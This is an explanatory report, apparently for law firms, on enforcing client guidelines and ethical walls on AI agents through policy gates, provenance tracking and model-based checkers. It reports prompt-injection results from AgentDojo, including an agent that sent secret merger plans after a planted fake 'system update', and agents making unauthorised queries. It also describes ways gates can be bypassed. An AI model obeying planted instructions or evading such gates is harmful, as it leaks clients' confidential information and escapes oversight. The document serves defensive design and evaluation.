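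Corners found the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. The same condition, attached to a tool that reactivates a phone line, blocked none of 44 calls. A law firm could run the same test on its own records. If a draft of R2 would have blocked nearly all of last month's emails to Alder, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the draft.

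### What the gate did to violations

In the main test, both the agent and the simulated customer ran on Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google with 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Corners ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with and without the gate. It counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, because a gate judged by its own rules would look perfect.

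| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Runs that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that completed it with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In the airline test, the 2.6% covers only the state-changing calls (those that alter a record, such as a booking or a refund) that the gate let through. The gate refused 226 attempts, so the agent carried out only a third as many of these calls as it did without the gate. It still completed somewhat more tasks, and the share it completed three times out of three rose from 23% to 37%, which is unlikely to be chance. In the retail test, the number of calls hardly changed, so inactivity can't explain the fall in violations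 there.

The airline agent's violation rate without the gate depends partly on how one reads the airline policy, which requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent updates the booking database. Corners took this to mean a separate yes for each change. If one yes can cover several changes that the agent has announced together, the rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, while the rate with the gate stays at 2.6%. The retail rates become 13.6% without the gate and 5.3% with it. The gate still greatly reduces violations on the looser reading, but the stricter reading accounts for nearly half of the airline agent's original violations.

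Corners also ran the airline test with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, without translating the policy again. Violations fell from 86.9% of state-changing calls to 7.1%, though the latter is only two calls out of 28 because the gate let through very few of this agent's changes. Task completion still rose, from 22.8% of runs to 46.8%, so a firm may be able to change its model and keep its rules.

The ten machine-drafted airline rules did about as well as a set of 16 written by people. The drafting took 40 calls to the model and ran on the company's own machines, which would suit a law firm whose client guidelines are confidential. However, none of this was legal work. An airline policy is short and refers to records in one database, whereas Alder's guidelines may refer to schedules, emails and phone calls.

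### Clauses that never became rules

The gate's remaining failures came mostly from gaps in the translation. Of the 40 violations left in the retail test, 21 were of two clauses for which the system had no rule, one limiting where a refund may go and the other forbidding the exchange of an item for itself. Another 14 were of the confirmation clause, chiefly because its rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address. The last five were of a clause requiring the agent to look up the order first. All three airline violations concerned baggage charges.

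The count of violations has gaps too. At first the hand-written checker also missed the refund and exchange violations, and the gated retail violation rate was 3.3%. After an audit exposed the problem, Corners added the two clauses to the checker and the rate rose to 6.9%, although the agent's behavior had not changed. The system drew candidate rules from only six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the twelve in the retail policy. If a clause is missing from both the gate and the checker, its violations appear in neither figure.

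An audit of refusals found a rule that was too strict. The airline policy says that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but it lets customers upgrade the cabin if they keep the same flights. One tool handles both changes, and the rule blocked every call to that tool for a basic economy booking. The auditors confirmed four wrongful refusals. The hand-written checker contained the same mistake, so comparing it with the gate could not have revealed the problem. A firm runs a similar risk if the same programmer writes R2 and its tests.

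Other refusals result from a deliberate design choice. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. Corners defends this by arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved. A law firm could reasonably decide to allow a retry when an email bounces.

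### When the agent has to act on what it reads

The greatest harm to legitimate work appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary office tasks with prompt injection attacks. It contains no written policies, so Corners wrote a one-page policy for each of the benchmark's four sets of tasks. The central rule in most of these policies let the agent act only on a target the user had named, such as a payee, an address or a web link. The banking policy also allowed past payees.

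| Tasks | Successful attacks, no gate | Successful attacks, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |

In Slack, a workplace messaging service, a typical legitimate task is to summarise an article that a colleague has posted and send the summary to the team. The user hasn't named the link, so the gate blocks it, just as it would block a link that an attacker had planted. In banking, the gate likewise blocked a payment when a user asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill.

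Legal work contains plenty of such tasks. If an associate asks the agent to acknowledge a letter from the other side's lawyers, the lawyers' address may appear only on the letterhead, and this rule would block the reply. R2 should block fewer legitimate tasks because the approved addresses are already in the matter record, although the benchmark didn't test a rule of that kind. The nearest comparison is the banking list of past payees. In eight of 288 attacks, the agent obeyed the planted instruction but sent the money to a payee already on the list, so the gate let the payment through.

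### What other translation systems verify

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, from the company Sondera, describes a system in which a language model drafts Cedar rules and two critics review them. The first critic, which is ordinary software, checks that the rules are valid Cedar and match the descriptions of the agent's tools, and looks for rules that contradict each other or have no effect. The second is another language model, which judges whether the rules mean the same as the original text. If either critic finds a problem, the drafting model tries again.

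Sondera tested this on an agent for hospital records, using an 88-rule policy that Hong and colleagues had written for an earlier study. Hong's team had coded 23 of those rules by hand. Sondera replayed 300 recorded runs of ordinary tasks through its own rules. The agent had tried to write to a patient's record in 89 of those runs, and the gate blocked all 89.

The paper takes this as evidence that its rules cover more of the policy, but a gate that refused every write would also have scored 89 out of 89. The two rules that fired most often require the user's confirmation, which an agent in a recording can't ask for after a refusal. The paper acknowledges that it measured coverage, not whether the agent remained useful.

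Two of Sondera's rules show how easily a rule can depart from the policy it translates. One clause requires the agent to retrieve only what it needs, but the rule blocks only requests for more than 50 records at a time, so a request for 50 irrelevant records passes. Another clause allows access only for patient care, but the rule checks only whether the agent's call gives "patient care" as its purpose. The gate therefore relies on a purpose stated by the model it is supposed to control. A law firm would make the same mistake if its gate released Birch's files whenever the agent gave "conflict check" as the reason.

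Datla and colleagues built a system that produces structured rules for other software to enforce. It checks the rules' format, uses a logic solver to look for contradictions, and has a language model review each rule. They compared its output with rules that human annotators had extracted from four documents. The system found at least one rule in 55% of the passages that the annotators had marked in the EU's AI Act, and in 76% of those in the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health records law. The contents of the rules matched much less well, with the average similarity between the system's and the annotators' entries ranging from 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

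Merging duplicates can also lose part of a policy. The system combined two provisions of the AI Act. One requires a provider to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and the other requires it to record why it needed sensitive data. Datla and colleagues treat these as a single obligation, but a lawyer would probably see separate duties to investigate and to record the reasons.

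They also tested three of the HIPAA rules on an assistant. On 60 prompts, many of them disguised attempts to get a forbidden answer, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%, as judged by a language model. The rules filtered the assistant's answers, not its tool calls. The result is encouraging for those three rules but is little evidence about the others.

Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) generate separate Python code to guard each tool. *NOMOS* reports that their system rewrites the code until it passes tests based on a language model's examples of compliance and violation, and that 61 hand-written tests then score the result. These tests give assurance only about the cases they cover. *PolicyGuard* (2026) adds that the guards have no access to the conversation, so they can't check whether the agent followed the required steps in it. At a law firm, such a guard could not detect a partner's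 approval given in the chat, which is another reason to keep approvals in the matter record.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google, goes furthest by trying to prove that the policy code meets a formal contract for every possible input. A language model writes both the policy function, in Python, and the contract. The system then looks for ambiguities, runs tests, and passes the function and contract to a program verifier, which attempts the proof. If the proof fails, the model revises its work.

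| System | What it verifies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| *NOMOS* | Each rule can work with the tools it governs, and doesn't block most successful past work | Whether the condition means what the clause means |
| *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* | The rules are valid, fit the tools and don't conflict | Whether the second model judged the meaning correctly, and whether the agent can still work |
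| Datla and colleagues | The rules have the right format and don't conflict, with a sample compared against human work | Whether a gate can apply each rule as it stands |
| Zwerdling and colleagues | The code passes its tests | Cases that the tests leave out |
| Miculicich and colleagues | The code meets its formal contract | Whether the contract matches the policy |

### A proof can cover the wrong rule

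A contract of this kind has the form {*P*} code {*Q*}. If condition *P* holds before the code runs, condition *Q* must hold afterwards. For R2, *P* might be that the function has received a list of recipients and a list of approved addresses. Let *R* be the set of recipients and *A* the set of approved addresses. Leaving the partner's exception aside, the right version of *Q* is

allow ⇒ for every *r* in *R*, *r* is in *A*

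so the function may allow an email only if every recipient is on the approved list. Now suppose the language model misreads R2 and writes

allow ⇒ for at least one *r* in *R*, *r* is in *A*

It then writes code that allows an email as soon as it finds one approved recipient. The verifier can correctly prove that this code always meets the second contract. But the gate will still send the second email in the Alder example because the finance director is on the list, and the head of tax will receive the bid summary.

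The verifier can't catch this because it compares two formal texts and never uses Alder's guidelines. In *VeriGuard*, a language model writes both texts from the same request, so one misunderstanding can easily appear in both. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say the proof's value depends on a person checking that the contract reflects what they meant. Their system can send the user questions about ambiguities, but if no user is available, a module picks the most plausible answers.

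A proof also assumes that its inputs are correct. At run time, *VeriGuard* uses a language model to extract the recipients from the agent's text and pass them to the proven code. One example in the paper's instructions to the model has an email addressed to alex@example.com and to a person identified only as Dona Jhonson. The expected output gives her address as dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. If the agent's email went to a different Dona, the code would correctly approve an address the email wasn't sent to. For R2, the gate should take the addresses directly from the tool call.

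Formal proof is still useful because tests cover a limited number of emails, while a proof covers all of them, including combinations of recipients that nobody would think to try. But the published results don't show how much the proof added. In an ablation, which adds the parts of a system one at a time, writing the policy code cut the average success rate of attacks from 53.5% to about 10%. According to the paper, the rate had reached zero before the proof was added.

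Even a correct translation of the text may not give Alder what it wants. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes the policy an organisation has specified from the policy it requires, and defines a gap as any situation in which the two disagree about an action. If Alder forgot to remove a departed executive from Schedule 2, the agent will keep sending him the bid even if the clause, the contract and the code all agree. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise warns that enforcement cannot recover a condition that the formal policy omits. Successful compilation also proves little. In *ActPlane* (2026), a model produced valid code for all 607 policies within two attempts, which shows only that the code was well formed.

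The firm therefore needs a lawyer to check that each clause in the guidelines has a rule in the code, and to check each rule against the guidelines for restrictions the model added. Before seeing the code, the lawyer who negotiated R2 should also write several example emails and decide what should happen to each.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends such independently written scenarios, together with mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately puts an error into a rule to see whether any test fails. For R2, the tester could change "every recipient" to "at least one recipient". If the lawyer's examples include only emails sent entirely to the deal team or entirely to outsiders, they will all still pass. An email to both the finance director and the head of tax will expose the change.

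## How are ethical walls and client restrictions enforced on an agent?

R1 keeps the Alder team out of Birch's files. Law firms' existing ethical wall software can enforce part of this rule, because it controls which people may open which documents and an agent can work behind the same walls. That makes R1 look like the easiest of the five rules to enforce. But an agent also keeps notes, writes summaries and passes results to other agents, and any of these could carry Birch's information to the Alder team without anyone on that team opening a Birch file.

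### Walls built for people

*Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026), a post for Harvey, describes how firms keep walls today. A conflicts system records the firm's clients, matters and walls. The document management system stores the firm's files and applies access lists to them. Firms also use restricted email groups and sometimes separate floors, and they send written notices to the people behind the wall. Intapp sells the best-known software for managing walls and claims that more than 70 of the 100 largest US law firms use it.

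A wall can list the people who may enter a matter or the people who may not. A list of permitted people is safer, as with the approved addresses for R2, because it keeps a new secretary on the Alder team out of Birch's files even if nobody updates it. But iManage, which sells document management systems, says in *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?* that many organisations leave most documents open to everyone and lock only a few. Open files help lawyers find and reuse each other's work.

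Open files also did limited harm when only people searched them. iManage's *Governance is the ignition, not the handbrake* (2026) points out that most people open only a small part of what they can access. That habit doesn't limit an agent. Pereyra estimates that a junior associate reviews 30 to 50 documents a day, while an agent can process hundreds in minutes. The supervising lawyer sees the finished work but cannot check every document behind it.

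In Pereyra's view, the breach is complete once an agent opens a walled document, even if no lawyer sees the result. A firm that disagrees would have to prove that the document didn't influence the agent's later work, and no monitor can observe that influence. He also reports that document systems often fail open, meaning that they grant access when they can't determine whether it's allowed and log it for later review. He wants agents to fail closed by skipping the document and flagging the gap. Without the flag, a lawyer may mistake a partial review for a complete one.

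Most agents today inherit the permissions of the person who starts them, according to iManage. This works well for the simple form of R1. The associate on the Alder team can't open Birch's submission, so an agent running under her account can't either, as long as the firm has filed the submission correctly and kept the access lists current. There is no obvious equivalent for an agent that runs overnight without anyone starting it. iManage's *Agentic AI begins with Model Context Protocol* asks how to preserve ethical walls when no human is directly involved, and admits it has no answer yet.

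### The Brewer and Nash model

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) defines walls of this kind mathematically for financial analysts who advise companies that may compete with each other. The model puts all files about one company into a company dataset and groups competing companies into conflict classes.

Suppose the firm also acts for a bank called Cedar. Alder and Birch belong to the class "bidders for the target", and Cedar belongs to the class "banks". A reader may open a file in either of two cases: the reader has already opened files of the same company, or the reader has opened nothing in that conflict class. In symbols, let *y* be a file's company and *x* its conflict class. Reader *u* may open file *r* if and only if, for every file *c* that *u* has already opened,

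*x*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *x*<sub>r</sub> or *y*<sub>c</sub> = *y*<sub>r</sub>

An associate who has opened Alder's offer may not open Birch's submission, which fails both halves of the test because Birch is a different company in the same class. She may open Cedar's loan agreement because it is in a different class.

A reader who has not yet opened any files may open either bidder's, but is then barred from the other's. That freedom suits an analyst who is choosing clients, but R1 is stricter because the firm has already assigned its teams. The firm can get the result R1 requires by recording each lawyer as having opened her own client's files before she starts.

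The history covers only what a person has read on the firm's computers, so a lawyer who joins from Birch's previous law firm knows Birch's secrets but has a blank record. Administrators have to exclude such people by name, and iManage's *Changes in this document version* describes a setting for doing so. KMWorld's *iManage Improves Security Policy Manager and Threat Manager* reports that iManage's commercial wall software also uses history, and can automatically exclude people from opposing projects based on their past document access and billing.

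Controlling reading alone leaves a gap. Suppose one lawyer works for Alder and Cedar, and another for Birch and Cedar. If the first copies Alder's price into a Cedar file, the second can read it there, and neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule on writing. Reader *u* may write to file *b* only if the read rule lets *u* open it and *u* can read no file *a* for which

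*y*<sub>a</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>b</sub> and *y*<sub>a</sub> ≠ *y*<sub>0</sub>

Here *y*<sub>0</sub> marks sanitised information, which is disguised so that readers can't tell which company it came from. Brewer and Nash assume that this is possible, but note that it takes enough data to prevent readers from working out the source. With two bidders there isn't enough, because an Alder lawyer who reads that "another bidder" has offered 400 million knows who it is.

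Under the write rule, a lawyer who has read unsanitised files from both Alder and Cedar may write to neither client's files, so a lawyer with ten clients could hardly draft anything. The rule is easier to apply to agents, because a firm can start a separate agent for each matter and give it only that client's files.

Separate agents create a new loophole if the firm checks only the agent. Brewer and Nash insist that the rule must apply to the human user, because otherwise anyone could read Alder's files through one program and Birch's through another. In their extended model, a user can open a file through a program only if the user's history permits it and the file is on the list that the program may use. For R1, the gate should therefore withhold Birch's submission from an Alder associate who starts a new agent with an empty memory.

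### An agent that remembers

Suppose instead that one agent serves both teams and keeps notes between sessions. On Monday a Birch lawyer asks it to read a board paper, and it saves the note "Birch will stop at 400 million". On Tuesday an Alder associate asks it for advice on the next bid. The agent's software searches its notes for anything relevant and adds this one to the context window.

A check on document permissions would find nothing wrong, since Tuesday's session opened only Alder's files. If the gate counts the agent as a reader under Brewer and Nash, it will block the agent from all of Alder's files, because the agent has already read Birch's. That protects Birch but leaves the Alder team without an agent.

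A more useful design treats each note as a file with a company label. The Birch note then stays out of any session that an Alder lawyer starts, and the agent can continue its other work. In practice this means keeping a separate memory for each matter, which is close to Pereyra's recommendation to make the matter a hard security boundary. The drawback is that the agent also loses harmless information between matters, such as a partner's preference for short emails, though a lawyer could approve individual notes for use across matters.

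The IARDC's sample policy tells staff to delete conversations and memory functions when a matter closes. This is sensible, but it wouldn't help here because both bids are still live. The firm also needs to keep the record of who read what after it deletes the contents, or the read rule will treat everyone as if they had read nothing.

### What the Harvey integration checks

Intapp and Harvey announced in February 2026 that they would bring Intapp's ethical walls into Harvey. Intapp said the integration would make "interactions within Harvey's enterprise AI deployments" respect compliance obligations. It became generally available on 23 July. Firms still create and change their walls in Intapp, and Harvey copies them.

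According to Harvey's official release notes, *Ethical Walls* (2026), the walls cover threads (conversations with the assistant), vaults (collections of documents), review tables, shared spaces, playbooks and completed workflow agents. Harvey imports the firm's matters and each wall's members, usually picks up changes within minutes, and removes access for anyone a new wall excludes. Folders synchronised from iManage keep their matter numbers.

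The early-access version of Harvey's *Ethical Walls* covered only the assistant and vaults, and applied walls only when one user shared something with another. The release covers more of the product, but sharing is still the main trigger. According to the release notes, "Walls are not implicated if nothing is shared." Harvey's help page adds that restricted users can't see an item once somebody has attached a walled matter to it.

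According to Harvey's *Setting Up Intapp Walls for AI (For Admins)* (2026), administrators control all this with two settings, both off by default. One turns the walls on, and the other requires users to attach a matter before they share a thread, vault or review table.

| What the Alder associate does | What Harvey does |
|---|---|
| Shares a vault attached to Matter 101 with a lawyer whom the wall excludes | Blocks the share and explains why |
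| Shares a vault with no matter attached | Asks for a matter if the second switch is on, and otherwise has no wall to apply |
| Shares a playbook with no matter attached | Allows it, whichever way the second switch is set |
| Exports a summary and emails it from another program | Has no control over it |
| Works alone with the agent and shares nothing | Applies no sharing check |

In its launch announcement, Harvey (2026) claims that it blocks a resource when it can't confirm access, and Intapp repeats the claim. The block can't apply to every item without a matter, since users can share playbooks, spaces and workflow agents that have none, according to the help page. A firm should ask what "cannot be confirmed" covers, for example whether Harvey blocks everything when its connection to Intapp fails.

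The integration closes a real gap. iManage describes users who upload walled documents to an AI vault, where the document system no longer controls access, and then share the vault with a colleague outside the wall. But R1 also forbids an agent from retrieving Birch's submission for an Alder associate, even if the associate shares nothing. In March, Pereyra called for enforcement at retrieval, in the context window and on output, and claimed that Harvey's walls worked at all three layers. The July documentation describes checks on sharing and viewing. For retrieval, the firm still depends on the permissions in the system that the agent searches.

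### Legora, iManage and NetDocuments

Legora, a competitor of Harvey, announced its own partnership with Intapp on 25 August 2026. The promised integration comes closer to what R1 needs. According to Intapp's *Supercharged AI for the practice of law*, the walls screen "every document retrieval and agent action before it executes". That page uses the present tense, but according to the press release from Intapp (2026), the companies will deliver the integrations in phases and give details of availability later. A firm choosing a product should therefore get a delivery date in writing.

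The document management vendor iManage offers a connector, based on the Model Context Protocol, that lets outside AI tools search and save documents. iManage claims in *Model Context Protocol* that a tool can never see or change anything its user may not, and that iManage logs every interaction. NetDocuments, a rival, makes a similar claim for connections to ChatGPT and Claude, and adds that no content leaves its platform.

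That last claim is hard to accept as stated. According to iManage's own paper, every query puts something into the other system's context window, even if it is only an excerpt or a document's author and date. The receiving system then applies its own controls, so a wall in the document system can stop the agent from opening Birch's submission but cannot control an excerpt that another tool has already received.

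A firm may also have sensitive files outside the document system, in network folders, SharePoint or Microsoft Teams. According to a National Law Review article that favours Intapp's product, the document system's own access controls don't cover those files. But iManage claims that its wall software, Security Policy Manager, passes policies on to Teams and other connected systems, and KMWorld lists file shares among the places it covers. A firm that relies on iManage should check which of its file stores the walls cover.

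None of these vendors' accounts cites an independent test. A firm can run a basic one by putting a document with an invented phrase into a walled test matter. Someone the wall excludes then asks the agent for that phrase through search, its memory and a shared vault. If the agent returns the phrase by any of these routes, the wall has failed.

### When a client limits AI

An ethical wall restricts a document according to who requests it, while a client's ban on AI applies to every agent, including the one that works for that client's own legal team. To enforce the ban, the firm has to turn the note in the client's file into a field in the matter record, and an automated check has to read that field before any AI tool receives a document.

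| Client's term | Field in the matter record | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| No generative AI on our matters | AI use: none | Withholds the matter's documents from every AI tool |
| Only the system we have approved | Approved systems | Withholds them from all other systems |
| Ask us before each use | Approvals, with task and date | Holds the job until an approval exists |
| Research only, no drafting | Permitted tasks | Blocks the tools that create and edit documents |

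The rule in the last row is only partly enforceable. An agent without drafting tools can still write a contract clause in its reply to the associate, and the gate would have to check the content of the reply to block it.

The gate must check the restrictions on the matter each document belongs to, whichever matter the agent is working on. Suppose another client, Elm, has banned AI. The Alder agent searches the firm's old agreements for a useful clause and finds one in Elm's files. Alder's record contains no restriction, so a gate that checks only that record will let the agent read Elm's agreement. Some AI search tools process documents in advance to build an index. With these tools, the firm has to apply the ban before indexing, because by the time the agent retrieves a document, the tool has already processed it.

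Vendors have been slow to supply this control. A user on the feedback forum of Box, a file storage company, wrote that a law firm with such a client would have to switch off Box's AI for its whole account. Another user pointed out that switching it off for one person isn't enough, because a colleague with AI enabled can still process the files that person shares. This is only a forum thread, but the second user identified the central design problem, which is that the restriction has to attach to the document.

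The ability to block AI tools by client, matter, department or office was probably the most requested addition to iManage's ethical wall software, and in mid-2026 it was still on the roadmap. The company gives child protection cases as an example of work that should never reach an AI tool. *iManage unveils AI context fabric for governed knowledge* (Salivio, 2026) reported in May that tighter restrictions by client and matter were coming. *iManage to launch governed AI legal platform in October* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August that a new platform was planned. Until a firm has confirmed that its version includes the control, the dependable way to honour a ban on AI tools is to keep the client's files where those tools have no access.

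### A summary that crosses the wall

Even when every file is behind the right wall, an agent can leak information by putting it in a new document. Suppose the firm's knowledge department, which sits outside both teams, has an agent that writes a weekly digest for all the firm's competition lawyers. The agent may lawfully read Birch's submission, and it summarises the main argument in the digest. The Alder team then receives Birch's argument in a document with no Birch label, without any Alder lawyer opening a Birch file.

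Brewer and Nash's write rule would prevent this, because an agent that can read Birch's files may not write to a shared place. It would also block a digest based entirely on published decisions, since the rule depends on what the agent can read rather than what it actually used. A less restrictive check needs provenance, the record of which sources a piece of information came from.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a system called FORGE that keeps such a record. FORGE stores each message, tool call and tool result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The links can run from one agent to another. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the links backwards and applies rules written in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts. Here is R1 in that style, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and".

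```
CarriesBirch(e) :- ReturnsFile(e, matter_202).
CarriesBirch(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), CarriesBirch(f).

Deny(a) :- ReachesAlderTeam(a), CarriesBirch(a).
```

An event carries Birch's information if it returns a file from Matter 202 or depends on another event that carries it. The second condition is recursive, so the label passes along a chain of events of any length. In the following example, the knowledge department's agent gives its summary to a second agent, which sends the newsletter.

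| Event | Depends on | Carries Birch's information? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The first agent opens a published decision | The request for a digest | No |
| 2. It opens Birch's submission | Event 1 | Yes, because the file is from Matter 202 |
| 3. It writes a summary | Events 1 and 2 | Yes, through event 2 |
| 4. It passes the summary to the second agent | Event 3 | Yes |
| 5. The second agent proposes an email to all competition lawyers | Event 4 | Yes, so FORGE blocks the email |

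FORGE links each output of a model to everything in that model's history, without trying to work out which sources the model really used, because any of them may have had an effect. So if the first agent had opened Birch's submission before the published decision, even the published decision would carry the Birch label. FORGE is designed to risk over-blocking from extra links because the rule can't detect a source whose link is missing.

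When many agents run at once, a list of events in time order would produce more false alarms and miss more violations than FORGE's graph. For example, if one agent opens Birch's submission at 10:01 and an unrelated agent emails Alder at 10:02, the two events are next to each other in the list but have no link between them in the graph.

### How well FORGE did in tests

The most direct test of leakage used a small, older model, GPT-4.1-mini, with access to classified files and email. A user asked the agent to summarise a document about a company. The document contained a fake system update, supposedly approved by executives, with orders to send secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". The agent sent the plans in all five trials when its only safeguard was an instruction against leaking. With FORGE, it never sent them under any of three versions of the policy, and it still completed a legitimate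 summary every time.

One of those policies let the agent read everything and blocked outside email only when the agent's context contained both untrusted text and sensitive data. The average time per job rose from 5.3 to 11.1 seconds under this policy, partly because the agent needed extra steps after a refusal. A firm could use the same rule for a data room, where the seller supplies the documents and the agent also has the client's bid.

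Another test used a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and side effects. An agent needed a supervisor's approval before querying the US Food and Drug Administration's drug-label database, and the approval counted only for that agent's current session. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. A law firm could use the same design so that a partner's approval for one agent's task doesn't carry over to the next.

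A larger test used AgentDojo, the set of office tasks and planted instructions on which *NOMOS* failed to complete most of the legitimate Slack tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each set-up went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times. The following figures come from runs where the software also repeated the user's request after every batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark.

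| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the tools that the job needs | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with labels on the whole context | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with provenance rules for each action | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The policy in the third row blocks any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the context. The rules in the fourth row check whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. These rules stopped nearly as many attacks as the third-row policy and let the agent complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks, though still about a quarter fewer than with no added defence. Picking the tools in advance preserved more ordinary tasks but let through about three times as many attacks.

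The R1 rule above resembles the third row, since one Birch document in the context blocks everything that would reach the Alder team. Applying it to agents with access to both sides would probably block a lot of legitimate work. Using separate agents for separate matters avoids most of that, because the Birch label then seldom arises. Provenance is most useful for the few agents that have to work across matters, such as the one that writes the digest.

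Some of the remaining attacks succeeded through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this test. This gap would matter a great deal for R1, because an agent that tells an Alder associate what Birch is planning has broken the wall without sending an email or saving a file. The firm therefore has to treat the reply as an action that needs permission.

Speed shouldn't be an obstacle, since FORGE typically took less than a millisecond to decide with 32 agents running at once. In customer-service tests with three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the average share of tasks completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. None of the tests involved legal work.

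### Where the trail breaks

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate and the record of events is accurate and complete. Code that opens its own network connection, for example, can bypass both the gate and the record. Storage is a more ordinary risk for a law firm. If the first agent saves its summary in a common folder and another agent opens it a week later, the gate needs a link between the two events. The simplest way to provide one is to store the Birch label with the file, and any system that receives a copy has to enforce the label too.

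Information is harder to trace when it passes through a person. If a knowledge lawyer reads the summary and types its main point into a new request, FORGE records a message from a user. By convention, it links that message to the last one the user could see in the conversation, but it has no record of what she read elsewhere. Written notices and separate teams remain necessary because only they address what a person remembers.

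Sometimes a firm wants part of the information to cross an ethical wall. FORGE demonstrated this kind of partial sharing on OpenClaw, a personal assistant whose shared memory could reveal a private medical appointment to the user's manager. FORGE split the assistant into four agents with separate memories and allowed questions along only four of the twelve possible routes between them. When the manager's agent asked whether Alex, the user, was free that week, the private agent drafted a reply that mentioned doctor's appointments and stress over a failed client pitch. FORGE blocked the reply. For the second attempt, the model received only the rejected draft and the reason it was blocked, so it could remove details but had no files from which to add new ones. The new reply gave only the times when Alex was free or busy.

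A law firm could use the same method to tell the Alder team that a partner is unavailable on Thursday without revealing that she is meeting Birch. But the rule that blocked the first draft relied on a second language model to decide whether the text gave reasons for Alex's absences. The researchers acknowledge that such a check can miss a cleverly worded reply, and they call its error rate under attack an open problem.

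## What can be done with rules that need judgement?

FORGE used a second language model to judge whether a reply revealed why Alex was busy, because no list or label could settle the question. R5, the duty to tell Alder promptly of material developments, needs the same sort of judgement. If the agent finds a press report of an industry-wide inquiry, somebody has to decide whether Alder needs to know, because the inquiry might delay Alder's bid by months or not affect it at all.

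A firm that doesn't want the agent to make this decision alone can have a second model check it, have a lawyer make it, or choose a model trained to apply principles.

### A second model checks the first

A model-based checker is a language model that receives a policy and a record of what the agent has done or proposes to do, and returns a verdict. For R5, the firm would give it the clause, the press report, a description of the bid and the messages Alder has already received. Since the agent breaks R5 by failing to propose an action, the software could run the checker each time the agent opens a new document and again before the session ends.

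Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, trained a small checker called PolicyGuard-4B. (The 2026 paper *PolicyGuard* is a separate project.) They took 733 recorded runs of an agent working on websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. GPT-4o drafted policies for these sites, such as not clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. The researchers paired policies with runs to make about 60,000 examples, and another model labelled most of them by imitating labels from human annotators. PolicyGuard-4B learned from these examples to answer "violation" or "no violation".

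It gave the right answer in 90.1% of test cases and took 22.5 milliseconds for each. Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, scored 89.8% and took more than a second. Llama Guard, a family of filters that Meta trained to detect harmful content, never scored above 58%, so a firm shouldn't expect an ordinary safety filter to check its policies. People who relabelled 287 of the examples agreed with the benchmark's labels 89.8% of the time, so the test probably can't distinguish between checkers that are much better than these.

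Missed breaches made up 90.3% of PolicyGuard-4B's mistakes. If the test set had the same share of breaches as the whole benchmark (42%), the checker missed about a fifth of breaches and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of compliant runs. Some of the common misses were runs in which the agent left out a final confirmation. The checker may also miss breaches of R5, since an agent breaks that rule by leaving something out too.

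PolicyGuard-4B performed less well as a live gate. It blocked 72% of the forbidden actions an agent proposed, but the share of tasks the agent completed within the policy rose only from 10.2% to 16.3%.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) breaks the judgement into smaller questions. Before the agent starts work, GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and rewrites them as logical formulas made up of true-or-false conditions. When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent takes four steps.

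1. It retrieves the rules for that type of action.
2. It uses language models and search tools to decide whether each condition is true.
3. It runs ordinary code to test whether the action breaks each rule.
4. It combines the results, with more weight on some rules than others, and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.

For R5, one condition might be "the agent has told Alder" and another "the news could change the timing of the bid". Code can check the first against the email log. A model still has to judge the second, which is a narrower question than whether the news is material.

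ShieldAgent reached the right verdict on about 91% of recorded runs from six web environments, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt was right about 75% of the time, and named 31.5% of the rules the agent had broken, compared with 90.1% for ShieldAgent. GPT-4o found more of the broken rules when asked about every rule in turn, but it also flagged 15% to 18% of the safe runs.

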